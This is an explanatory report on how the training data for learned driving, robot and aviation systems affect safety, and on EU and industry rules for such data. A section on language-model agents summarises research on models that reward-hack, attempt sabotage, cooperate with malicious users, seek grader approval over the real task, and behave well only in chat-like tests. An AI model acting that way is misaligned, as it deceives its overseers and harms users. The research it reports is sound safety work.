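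Research on driving simulators faces the same difficulty. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. They distinguish false confidence, where a vehicle passes in simulation but would fail on the road, from false alarms, where it fails only in simulation. Nearly all the studies reported some kind of validation, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that researchers should establish whether a discrepancy changes the vehicle's behaviour and, if so, whether it changes the test result. More realistic images may not affect how the vehicle drives, while a small timing error near a braking threshold can turn a pass into a fail. Running the simulation more often doesn't correct a modelling error,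 because every run contains it.

Robot arms are cheap enough for researchers to run the same policies in simulation and on real hardware, and several did so in 2026. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) tested five policies that had never trained on real data from the robot. *DREAM* (2026) and *SimFoundry* (2026) built their simulations from real scenes.

| Study | Simulated success rate compared with real | Order of the policies |
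|---|---|---|
| Hickok | 9 to 31 points too high | Identical |
| *DREAM*, two tasks | 7 to 14 points too low, with one exact match | No reversals |
| *SimFoundry*, stacking dishes and storing a marker | 32 to 66 points too low | No reversals |

In the most extreme case, a policy that stacked dishes successfully every time on the real robot succeeded only 34 percent of the time in simulation. These simulators are useful for choosing between policies but unreliable for estimating how often one will fail. A high correlation with real results doesn't make the estimates accurate, since a simulator that added 20 points to every policy's score would still correlate perfectly. A safety argument needs the failure rate itself, and Hickok's simulator made the system look safer than it was.

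Even the rankings may not carry over to a new setting. The overview *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites the strong correlations originally reported for SIMPLER, a simulator for robot arms, but Hickok cites a later study with 1,115 real trials in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking from the real trials.

### Combining demonstrations with simulated practice

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022), an early large-scale driving study, tested whether practice improves on imitation. The team, mainly at the robotaxi company Waymo, split over 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments and used 6.4 million of them for training. A separate classifier estimated how likely each segment was to produce a collision or near miss, so that the team could test the policies on difficult situations as well as ordinary ones.

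Their method, BC-SAC, trains a policy to maximise

expected return + λ × average log π(*a* | *s*) over the recorded actions

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward only penalises getting too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road, and the policy learns everything else about good driving from the demonstrations. Lu and colleagues compared it with plain imitation (BC), with imitation that practises in the simulator but has no reward (MGAIL), and with reinforcement learning without demonstrations (SAC). A failure is any segment with a collision or a departure from the road. All four did best on the hard segments, or close to it, after training on the most difficult tenth of the data:

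| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38 percent less often than MGAIL and 55 percent less often than plain imitation. Over all segments, however, MGAIL failed slightly less often and drove farther, so the reward helped mainly where demonstrations were scarce. Some of BC-SAC's safety may also come from driving shorter distances. A failure in 2.81 percent of ten-second segments is about one every six minutes, which is far too many for a real car.

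The simulator affected these numbers because other road users replayed their recorded movements and never reacted. If the policy braked earlier than the human driver had, the car behind could hit it. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each method and attributed 15 of BC-SAC's to such collisions, compared with 6 of MGAIL's. Some of these were probably false alarms, since real drivers would have avoided them. Training in such a simulator also gives a policy no practice at negotiating with people who react.

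Later work has made simulated driving look much more realistic by reconstructing recorded streets, so that the policy sees camera images from wherever it drives. *Lao Siji* (2026) used such scenes to retrain about 5 percent of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that could follow a lane but couldn't turn at junctions. It also reports that scores on recorded driving only weakly predict how well a policy drives when its actions affect what happens next. Rendering the images takes a lot of computation, and reinforcement learning needs many of them. *OPTED* (2026) reduces this computation by returning to the idea behind DAgger, with a teacher that needs no rendered images.

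Training in realistic scenes doesn't remove every limit of the original driving log. *AXE* (2026) trained a policy by reinforcement learning in 1,761 reconstructed scenes. The policy chooses among 8,192 manoeuvres taken from recorded driving, so it has fewer suitable options in rare situations and can't make a tight U-turn. Its planner also learned without traffic-light information and may run red lights.

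Some companies now learn the simulator itself from recorded driving, as a world model that generates what the cameras would see after each action. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with such a model substantially reduced collisions, but the tests were also simulated. *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports that road testers noticed better driving but gives no road-test figures. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a world model can reproduce recorded drives well and still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path. The same problem appears in a second version of the simulation lemma, in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, where the error bound for a learned model grows with the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. If no recorded driver ever swerved across a kerb, the policy trains on the world model's extrapolation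 of what happens next.

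## Whether training should mirror the world, over-represent danger or vary widely

In a driving log, events occur as often as they did on the roads where it was recorded. In a simulator, the developer chooses how often they occur, so a child can run out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 km, once in 10 km, or never. Broadly, the developer can copy real road conditions, make dangerous situations more common than they really are, or vary the simulated world far more than the real one varies.

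### Why a faithful log can miss a hazard

If a child runs into the road once per 100,000 km on average, a log of that length has a 37 percent chance of containing no such event. Recording about a thousand examples would take 100 million km of driving, nearly all of it uneventful.

With unlimited data, developers would not have to choose between representing ordinary driving and covering rare hazards, because a representative log would eventually contain everything. With a fixed budget, each kilometre used for a rare hazard is one less of ordinary driving. The usual solution is to oversample the hazard, making it more common in training than on the road. A developer working from a log can only repeat the recorded examples, so if the log contains three children, the network still learns from only those three, however often they are shown. A simulator can vary the child's speed, the gap between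 parked cars and the light, but this helps only if its pedestrians behave enough like real ones.

### How weights restore the true frequencies

Oversampling makes raw results misleading, but importance weights, like those used for the hospital records, can correct them. If a situation's share is *p* on the road and *q* in the data, the developer multiplies each result from that situation by *p*/*q* before averaging.

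A policy that hits the child in 20 percent of these encounters and otherwise has one collision per million km would have a true rate of 3 collisions per million km, 2 of them with children. If the developer simulates a million separate one-kilometre drives and puts a child in a tenth of them, the simulator will record about 20,000 collisions, nearly 7,000 times the true number. Weighting each drive with a child by 0.0001 and every other drive by 1.11 recovers the true rate, since 20,000 × 0.0001 + 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 3.

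The weights also change how far a typical estimate is from the truth:

| Share of simulated drives with a child | Weight with a child | Weight without | Standard deviation of the estimate, per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001%, as on the road | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.0001 | 1.11 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 0.00001 | 100 | 10 |

Moderate oversampling makes the estimate more precise, because the simulator measures the collisions with children almost exactly. The remaining error comes from ordinary driving. When oversampled drives make up 99 percent of the data, only 10,000 ordinary drives remain. These usually contain no collision, so the developer reports 2 per million. About one time in a hundred they contain one, and the estimate jumps to 102 per million. Reweighting therefore gives imprecise estimates when the data under-represent something common in operation.

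This is still far less demanding than reweighting hospital records, where the weights multiplied over every treatment decision. Here the policy under test controls every simulated drive and the developer changes only how often each kind of drive begins, so each drive needs only one ratio. One ratio would not be enough for a log of human driving, because the humans and the policy choose different actions.

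Estimating *p* is harder. If a company has seen the hazard three times in 300,000 km, its best estimate is once per 100,000 km, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.2 to 2.9 times per 100,000 km. The estimate of 2 collisions with children per million km could then be anything from 0.4 to nearly 6. Adding simulated children does not narrow this range, because a simulator can show how the policy handles the hazard, but only records of real driving can show how often it occurs.

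### When frequencies change what the policy learns

If the policy observes the whole state, the best action in that state does not depend on how common the state is. For example, a car that can see a child in its path should brake whether it meets one child in training or a million. With full observation, frequencies affect only how much the network trains on each state and, if the network is too small to learn everything, which errors it makes.

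If the car cannot see behind the van, however, the right speed depends on how likely a child is to be there. Suppose the car loses 1 unit of reward for slowing down and 1,000 for hitting a child, and there is a child behind one van in 10,000. Driving on has an expected loss of 0.1, so by this reward the car should not slow. If the simulator hides a child behind one van in ten, the expected loss is 100, and the policy learns to slow for every parked van. Some designers would welcome the extra caution, but they should get it by raising the collision penalty, where an assessor can see it, because in the data their decision looks like a fact about how often children are behind vans.

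### Waymo's curriculum study

An early large test of oversampling came from Waymo. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) had more than 14,000 hours of fleet driving, cut into over five million ten-second segments. In a random subset, about half the segments had no other moving road users, and another quarter had some that were not necessarily close enough to matter.

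To find the difficult segments, the researchers used simulations Waymo had already run to test other driving software. They trained a network on 5,600 segments where that software had caused a collision or near miss and 80,000 where it had not. The network could then score a new segment for difficulty without simulating it. They sorted the training segments into ten equal groups by score and trained the same kind of driving policy, an imitation learner that also practises in simulation, on different mixtures of these groups. The test set was a uniform random sample of 20,000 segments from the logs, so it reflected the fleet's usual mix of driving.

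| Training data | Collisions | Any failure | Distance compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 82% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78% |
| Mixture weighted towards hard segments | 1.17% | 3.07% | 81% |
| Mixture that grows harder during training | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80% |

"Any failure" includes leaving the road and leaving the planned route. The last two policies each used a tenth as much data as the first. The hardest group made up about 57 percent of the network's training examples in the fixed mixture, while its share rose from 10 to about 36 percent in the mixture that grew harder.

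The random tenth did as well as the full dataset, so another twelve thousand hours in the same proportions added no measurable benefit. The mixture that grew harder had about 15 percent fewer collisions than the full dataset, a difference of roughly two standard errors over ten training runs, which is decent evidence for a modest gain. Training on easy driving alone nearly tripled the collisions, so the evidence against it is much stronger.

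Oversampling also had drawbacks. The policies trained on the hardest tenth and on the fixed mixture did much better than the random-tenth policy on difficult segments. On easy segments they did no better, and sometimes worse, straying from the route or the road more often. Bronstein and colleagues conclude that easy segments had become too rare in training. The policy trained on the hardest tenth also covered less distance, possibly because it was overcautious, like the driver in the van example.

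They also experimented with weighting the training loss. Multiplying each segment's loss by *p*/*q* would cancel the oversampling on average, so they considered raising that weight to a power between 0 and 1. For a hazard that makes up one in 100,000 segments on the road (*p*) and one in ten in the data (*q*), a power of ½ gives it about 0.1 percent of the total weight, which is still a hundred times its share on the road.

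The hardest tenth of the data was selected from the full 14,000 hours, so a company that drove only a tenth as far would have recorded fewer of these difficult segments. The difficulty score can also find only hazards that resemble those other software had already failed to handle in simulation.

A representative test set is also not enough to assess rare hazards. Twenty thousand segments are about 56 hours of driving, or roughly 1,700 km at 30 km/h. If a child runs into the road once per 100,000 km on average, the chance that the set includes such an event is below 2 percent. An assessor can use this test to compare policies on fairly common failures, but would need a separate, weighted test for children running into the road.

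### Randomising the world

Oversampling needs someone to know which situations are dangerous. Domain randomisation asks for less. The developer draws the simulator's settings at random for each episode, and the policy learns to earn a high return on average over all of them:

maximise the average over ξ of *J*(π, ξ)

where ξ stands for one set of conditions, such as friction, sensor noise and the temper of other drivers, and *J* is the policy's expected return under them.

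Braking shows how varied training can help. A car's braking distance is *v*² / (2μ*g*), where *v* is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 36 km/h, the car needs about 7 metres to stop when the friction is 0.7 and 13 metres when it is 0.4. A policy trained only on a simulated dry road might brake 7 metres before a crossing and slide through it in the rain. A policy trained on frictions from 0.2 to 0.9 has trained with stopping distances of up to 26 metres. It can adjust if it can detect slipping. Otherwise, it has to choose one braking point for every surface, and a wider training range makes that compromise more cautious.

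The randomised frictions need not match the weather in any city, but their range must include the real conditions. This range excludes black ice, which has a friction of 0.1 and on which the car needs 51 metres to stop. The developer must also have thought of varying friction. Completeness therefore still matters, but it now applies to the list of settings and their limits.

### Gigaflow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach by training a driving policy in Gigaflow, a simulator from Apple, without any human driving data. The policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the paper's figure of under $5 per million km, the whole run would cost less than $8,000.

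The simulated world was small, with eight artificial maps totalling 136 km of lanes, which the simulator randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored. Up to 150 road users shared a map, and the same network controlled all of them, including cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Each had a random destination, size and set of reward weights. Most learned to drive normally, some were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The network received the settings of the vehicle it was controlling but not those of the others, so it had to handle other road users whose goals were hidden.

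As the policy improved, most of its experience became orderly driving in a straight line, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded up to 80 percent of the samples. They kept those where an action turned out noticeably better or worse than the critic had predicted. This filter serves the same purpose as Waymo's difficulty score, but it adapts to the policy's current weaknesses and needs no separate list of hard cases. Discarding the other samples also distorts training less than it seems to, because they would hardly have changed the policy.

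Rare skills still took a lot of practice. In a test where an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one, cars in the far lane sometimes got through after about 3 million km of training, and every car got through reliably after 90 million km.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks: CARLA, which has hand-designed scenarios, and nuPlan and Waymax, which start from recorded human driving. It beat the best previous system on each, even where that system was trained or designed specifically for the benchmark. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers themselves judged it to be at fault in five of these. They attributed the rest to traffic it could not avoid, such as vehicles swerving into it, or to scenarios that began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian.

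This is strong evidence that a policy's training data need not resemble its test conditions, because training included no recorded drivers and the real maps were new to the policy. But all the tests were simulated, and the policy was given the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, with some noise, whereas a real car has to estimate them from its sensors.

### What an incident rate refers to

Gigaflow also shows how much a safety figure depends on the situations in which it is measured. In its own simulator, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or over 3 million km, between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash.

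The Gigaflow figure comes from a version of the simulator in which every road user was a copy of the policy with its settings adjusted for safety, and vehicles responded to commands with less random error than in training. On Waymax, the policy had five at-fault collisions in 44,097 scenarios lasting 8 to 14 seconds, or about one every 20 to 34 hours. The same policy was thousands of times safer by the first measure than by the second. Neither measure estimates its risk on a real road, because copies set to drive safely are safer to drive among than human drivers, while the Waymax traffic follows a simple rule and sometimes swerves into other cars.

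To estimate the risk on the road from such results, a developer would need realistic simulated encounters and would have to weight the results by how often each kind of encounter happens on the intended roads. Self-play doesn't provide those frequencies or ensure that the encounters are realistic, even if it trains the policy well.

### How well the result has held up

Later studies support the idea of training without demonstrations but have found weaknesses in it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies by self-play for eventual use in Tartu, Estonia, using only a map of Tartu, so the geography matched the intended operating world exactly. In specially built tests, the policies nearly always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions. On CARLA and Waymax, however, they fell short of Gigaflow's results. They ignored stop signs,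 exploited flaws in the reward at traffic-light stop lines (reward hacking), and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. Policies can easily learn to rely on cooperation when the other drivers are copies of themselves, and a better map would not fix this.

*SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Its method rewards the policy for acting as a model trained on human driving would predict. This uses human data as a guide to what other people expect, not as the set of situations to practise. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow's reliance on synthetic maps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses the missing sensors by training the policy on rendered images, and uses a method based on DAgger to keep the amount of practice manageable.

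More variety does not always help. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that trained as the only learning car in its traffic with self-play versions that also controlled up to ten of the other vehicles. Self-play gave no consistent advantage across six tests, even with twice as many training updates. The plain self-play version averaged 93.1 points, while versions with added perturbations or data augmentation averaged between 92.2 and 92.4. These differences are small, but they give no reason to think that more randomisation will always make a policy safer.

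### Agents whose tasks nobody can list

Driving at least has a finite set of roads, vehicles and weather conditions. A language-model agent carries out tasks by writing code, running commands or using websites, and its users can ask for almost anything. Its developer can't specify the range of every condition, as domain randomisation requires, or the share of each, as weighting requires. The developer has to rely on good behaviour carrying over from training to situations that nobody anticipated.

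In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported giving a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then training it by reinforcement learning on coding environments the company used in production. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways the tasks had not rewarded, such as attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users.

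The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, based on human feedback, with chat-like prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the safety training had worked. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked. Because the researchers gave the model its knowledge of cheating, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal development. It does show that safety training can remove bad behaviour in the situations its data covers but leave it intact in others.

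Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They mixed a small amount of training on realistic conversations into a much larger programme of ordinary reinforcement learning, and in those conversations they rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model given the same amount of training without the conversations. These evaluations included tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful agentic behaviour. When all the trait conversations were about health, the model still improved on alignment tests unrelated to health.

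So training on conversations can improve conduct outside conversation. The two results may differ because Anthropic's researchers were trying to remove misbehaviour that the model had already learned in agentic work, whereas OpenAI taught its model good conduct alongside its other training. The OpenAI effect also varies between models. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings on OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. They suggest their synthetic conversations were not good enough to teach the newer models much, and that those models had less room to improve.

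### What stays the same in varied training

Varying a feature during training teaches a policy not to rely on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Moving the coin around would have separated this strategy from going to the coin. Language-model agents train on widely varied tasks, but nearly all of them have a grader that scores the result. A model could therefore learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that, a strategy called reward-seeking.

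Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Varied training can favor a general strategy over task-specific skills. With 10,000 attempts spread over ten tasks, a model gets 1,000 attempts at each and can learn the skills specific to each task. Spread over 1,000 tasks, it gets only ten attempts at each, but all 10,000 can still reinforce a strategy that applies to every task. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model of this kind, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough, though the rarer it is at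 first, the more variety this requires.

The same count favours any general strategy, including reading instructions carefully and checking one's own work. Whether reward-seeking beats these strategies depends largely on how often flawed graders reward apparent success more than real success. Adding tasks without improving the graders could therefore make a model both more capable and less trustworthy.

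Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, devised a way to measure reward-seeking. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the user preferred the opposite style, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style it believes its grader prefers, the difference between them measures reward-seeking. They applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and later versions followed the grader's preferences more. In a test where the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise, the late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

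This is evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it doesn't test the hypothesis about variety, because the researchers compared stages of one run rather than runs with more or fewer kinds of task. The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

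An assessor cannot rule out reward-seeking by auditing the training tasks, however complete they are. A model whose goal is to do the job and one whose goal is a good grade may behave identically on every task. Their behavior differs where the grader is mistaken or absent, which includes much of real use. *RL creates split personas* hypothesizes a related problem. A model earns no reward in training for treating a realistic website as real and leaving it alone, so it may learn to act as though every setting were simulated, even if it gives a sensible answer when asked about the setting.

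### Estimating an agent's risk in use

Weighting can still help with tasks the developer knows about. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one coding task in 10,000 and in one payment task in 100. If payment tasks make up 1 percent of its work, the overall rate is about 2 in 10,000. If the developer adds a shopping feature and payment tasks rise to 20 percent, the rate rises to about 21 in 10,000, even though the model is the same.

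The developer can test payments heavily because they are dangerous, then use records of customer requests to update how much each kind of task counts in the estimate. The estimate is sound if the model behaves the same in tests as in use. It does not cover kinds of task that first appear after release, and an agent with internet access may encounter new ones every day.

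## What regulators and standards require of training data

A developer who trains on deliberately unrepresentative data, as the Waymo and Gigaflow researchers did, may one day have to justify that choice to a regulator. In the European Union, the broadest rule on training data is Article 10 of the 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). It covers the data used to develop AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but no company has to comply with it until December 2027. Europe's aviation regulator has written more detailed objectives, which are not yet binding either, and the main road-vehicle standards are voluntary.

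### The qualified wording of Article 10

Article 10 places its duties on the provider, usually the company that develops a high-risk system and sells it under its own name. Paragraph 3 requires training, validation and testing datasets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the intended purpose.

The Act's relevance requirement has no qualifier, but training data need only be "sufficiently" representative. They therefore need not match operation exactly, though the Act gives no figure for how close they must be. The data must be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", so a provider with a gap in its data would have to explain why it could not fill it. The intended purpose also limits what the data must cover, so a delivery robot sold only for use in Los Angeles does not need training data that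 include snow.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had none of these qualifiers and required datasets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, softened this before adopting the law, so it would be hard to argue that Article 10 still requires literal completeness. Paragraph 2 even requires providers to identify gaps in their data and work out how to address them.

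Paragraph 2 also requires them to look for biases that could affect health and safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. A driving policy fits this description because its steering determines what its camera records next. Under paragraph 4, the data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. Logs from American pavements might not be enough for a robot in Helsinki, even if the weather were the same in both places.

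A combination of datasets can meet the criteria in paragraph 3 even if no single dataset does. A provider could therefore argue that a training set full of dangerous situations is acceptable alongside a test set that reflects ordinary driving, though no court has ruled on that reading.

It is less clear whether Article 10 covers a simulator. Its criteria apply when a provider uses datasets for training, and steps that a simulator generates on demand and discards moments later may not count as a dataset. But the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and simulated steps are used that way. If discarded steps were exempt, a developer could avoid scrutiny by deleting its data, so a cautious provider would assume that Article 10 applies.

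### When Article 10 applies, and to which products

A system can be high-risk because of its use, in fields such as employment or education, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. The duties for high-risk systems are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). Once the duties apply, a large company that breaches them could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

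Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The Act presumes that a provider complies if it follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the others were still in development. Providers therefore have no official benchmark yet for what "sufficiently representative" means in practice.

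Article 10 also applies to some products only indirectly. Under the 2024 text, it applies directly to a sepsis-dosing program that needs outside assessment as a medical device, but not to aircraft or road vehicles, which have their own safety laws. When the Commission writes AI rules under those laws, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. For aviation, Article 108 imposes this duty by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation, so aircraft manufacturers will follow Article 10 in the form the aviation rules give it.

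### EASA's objectives for aviation data

Issue 02 of the EASA concept paper, from March 2024, is the most detailed public account of what those rules might contain. EASA states that the paper is not "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA can refer to it in the formal documents that set the terms of a particular certification project, so an applicant may have to address its objectives before they become law.

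The objectives on data follow the order of the work:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the ODD for the learned component |
| DA-04 | Write requirements for the data, including origin, accuracy, completeness, representativeness and the independence of the test set |
| DA-07 | Validate these requirements, with experts reviewing the ODD's parameters, ranges and dependencies |
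| DM-01 | Collect data in line with the ODD and the requirements |
| DM-06 | Divide the data into training, validation and test sets |
| DM-07 | Verify the data against the requirements throughout |

The first objective gives applicants some control over how much data they need, because the learned component's ODD may be narrower than the conditions in which the whole system operates. A delivery company with no snowy logs could exclude snow from the network's ODD and have a remote operator drive in winter. The system would then have to detect snow reliably, so EASA expects requirements for monitoring the ODD and recognising unfamiliar inputs. In exceptional cases, a range may also be wider than operation needs if this improves performance, which is similar to training on a wider range of road frictions than any city has.

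EASA's suggested checks for completeness and representativeness can conflict. One check for completeness is to plot the data in two or three dimensions and see whether the points fill the plot evenly. Representativeness means sampling "according to the right distribution". Among the weather logs, log B is the most evenly spread, with a third of its trips in each kind of weather, but log C is closest to the right distribution, with one snowy trip in a hundred. EASA also wants particular attention to both properties in each of the three datasets, whereas Article 10 lets a combination of datasets meet its criteria. An applicant who oversamples snow for training would have to explain to EASA why the training data departs from the right distribution.

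When real data are insufficient, EASA allows applicants to add altered copies of existing examples, or synthetic data from models and simulators. It is stricter about the test set, which for safety-related applications should share no data points with the training and validation sets and should ideally come from real data. Synthetic data can be added to the test set where appropriate, such as for flight at the edge of an aircraft's limits.

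Objective LM-04 goes beyond the data and asks for a "quantifiable" bound on how much worse the model could do in operation than in development. One formula in the concept paper limits the difference in error rate to

√( ( *d* log(2*N*/*d*) + log(1/δ) ) / *N* )

where *N* is the number of training samples, δ the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *d* the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of models is. Fifty hours of driving at five samples a second gives 900,000 samples. With a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for a neural network, and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.81. A network that was wrong 1 percent of the time in development could be wrong 82 percent of the time in use without violating it. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take nearly 800 years of driving.

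EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless the amount of data is unreasonably large. The formula also assumes independent samples from the distribution the system will meet. This assumption fails for a driving policy, because consecutive video frames are not independent and the policy changes the distribution once it starts to drive.

### The proposals that follow, and reinforcement learning

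In November 2025, EASA began turning this guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA presents it as a response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 10. The notice proposes detailed specifications, which are non-binding technical standards that EASA itself adopts. They would cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them. According to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later.

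Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. The rules listed in EASA's terms of reference for this work include those on aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes and drone airspace.

According to EASA (2026), Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026, extends the technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. The proposal also explores "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. The announcement gives no criteria for judging a training simulator. The consultation ended on 12 August, and in early December EASA still listed the document as a proposal.

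The November 2025 proposal would therefore not cover a parcel drone that was trained by reinforcement learning and flies without human supervision, since it covers neither that training method nor that degree of automation. Issue 03 addresses both, but only as guidance, and EASA would still have to write the corresponding rules.

### The aviation industry's own standard

Regulators often leave technical detail to industry standards. For conventional airborne software, EASA and its American counterpart accept compliance with the standard DO-178C. The European aviation equipment standards body EUROCAE and the American organisation SAE International are writing ED-324/ARP6983, which is intended to be the equivalent for machine learning.

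ED-324 / ARP6983 has not been published yet. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the American regulator, gave June 2026 as the publication target. The list of deliverables from EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, now shows a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

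De Cacqueray and colleagues reported that ED-324 initially focuses on frozen supervised models. That focus excludes policies trained in simulators. It may admit a policy copied from driving logs, but the standard's data requirements would not necessarily reveal compounding error. EUROCAE is also preparing a separate document on reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027. Like ED-324, it is still a draft. It will only identify gaps in ED-324, which a later standard would have to fill.

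### How road-vehicle standards differ

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address the same problem for road vehicles. ISO 21448, from 2022, concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when a camera system works as designed but doesn't recognise a person in a wheelchair. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer makes the known hazardous scenarios safer by changing the system's design or restricting its use. The developer also searches for unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable, so the standard assumes that some will remain unknown.

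ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance specific to AI. Developers derive dataset requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, then analyse how shortcomings in the data could lead to a violation. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Neither document is law, but a manufacturer can cite them as evidence of good practice.

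EASA's objectives involve comparing the data with a description of the operating conditions, whereas the ISO documents put more weight on what could go wrong. For log A, a comparison of proportions makes the lack of snow look minor. Engineers analyzing hazards would ask what happens when the robot brakes on a slippery slope, and would find nothing about it in the log. Either approach could miss the gap if nobody identified snow as an operating condition or a hazard.

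### Applying the requirements to logs and simulators

Most of EASA's Issue 02 objectives can be applied to a driving log with some additions. Nearly all the objectives require different evidence for a simulator. The last two columns below extend the objectives to policies and are not EASA's text.

| Requirement | For logged trajectories | For a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Known origin | Record who or what chose the actions, and which drives the developer discarded | Record the simulator's version, settings and reward |
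| Completeness | Check the actions taken in each condition as well as the conditions | Check which conditions and events the simulator can produce, and which it cannot |
| Representativeness | Compare the log with the situations the new policy reaches | Compare the starting conditions with operation, and justify deliberate differences |
| Accuracy | Check actions, rewards and the order of events | Check what follows each action, including unusual ones |
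| Independent test data | Keep whole drives together, preferably separating places too | Test in situations absent from training, and on the real system |

An applicant could meet the independence objective literally and still defeat its purpose. If the engineers put every second video frame in the training set and the rest in the test set, the two sets share no data point. But frames a fifth of a second apart are almost identical, so the test would mostly measure memorization. For the Coco logs, it is sensible to split the data by drive, keeping each of the 3,040 drives entirely in one set.

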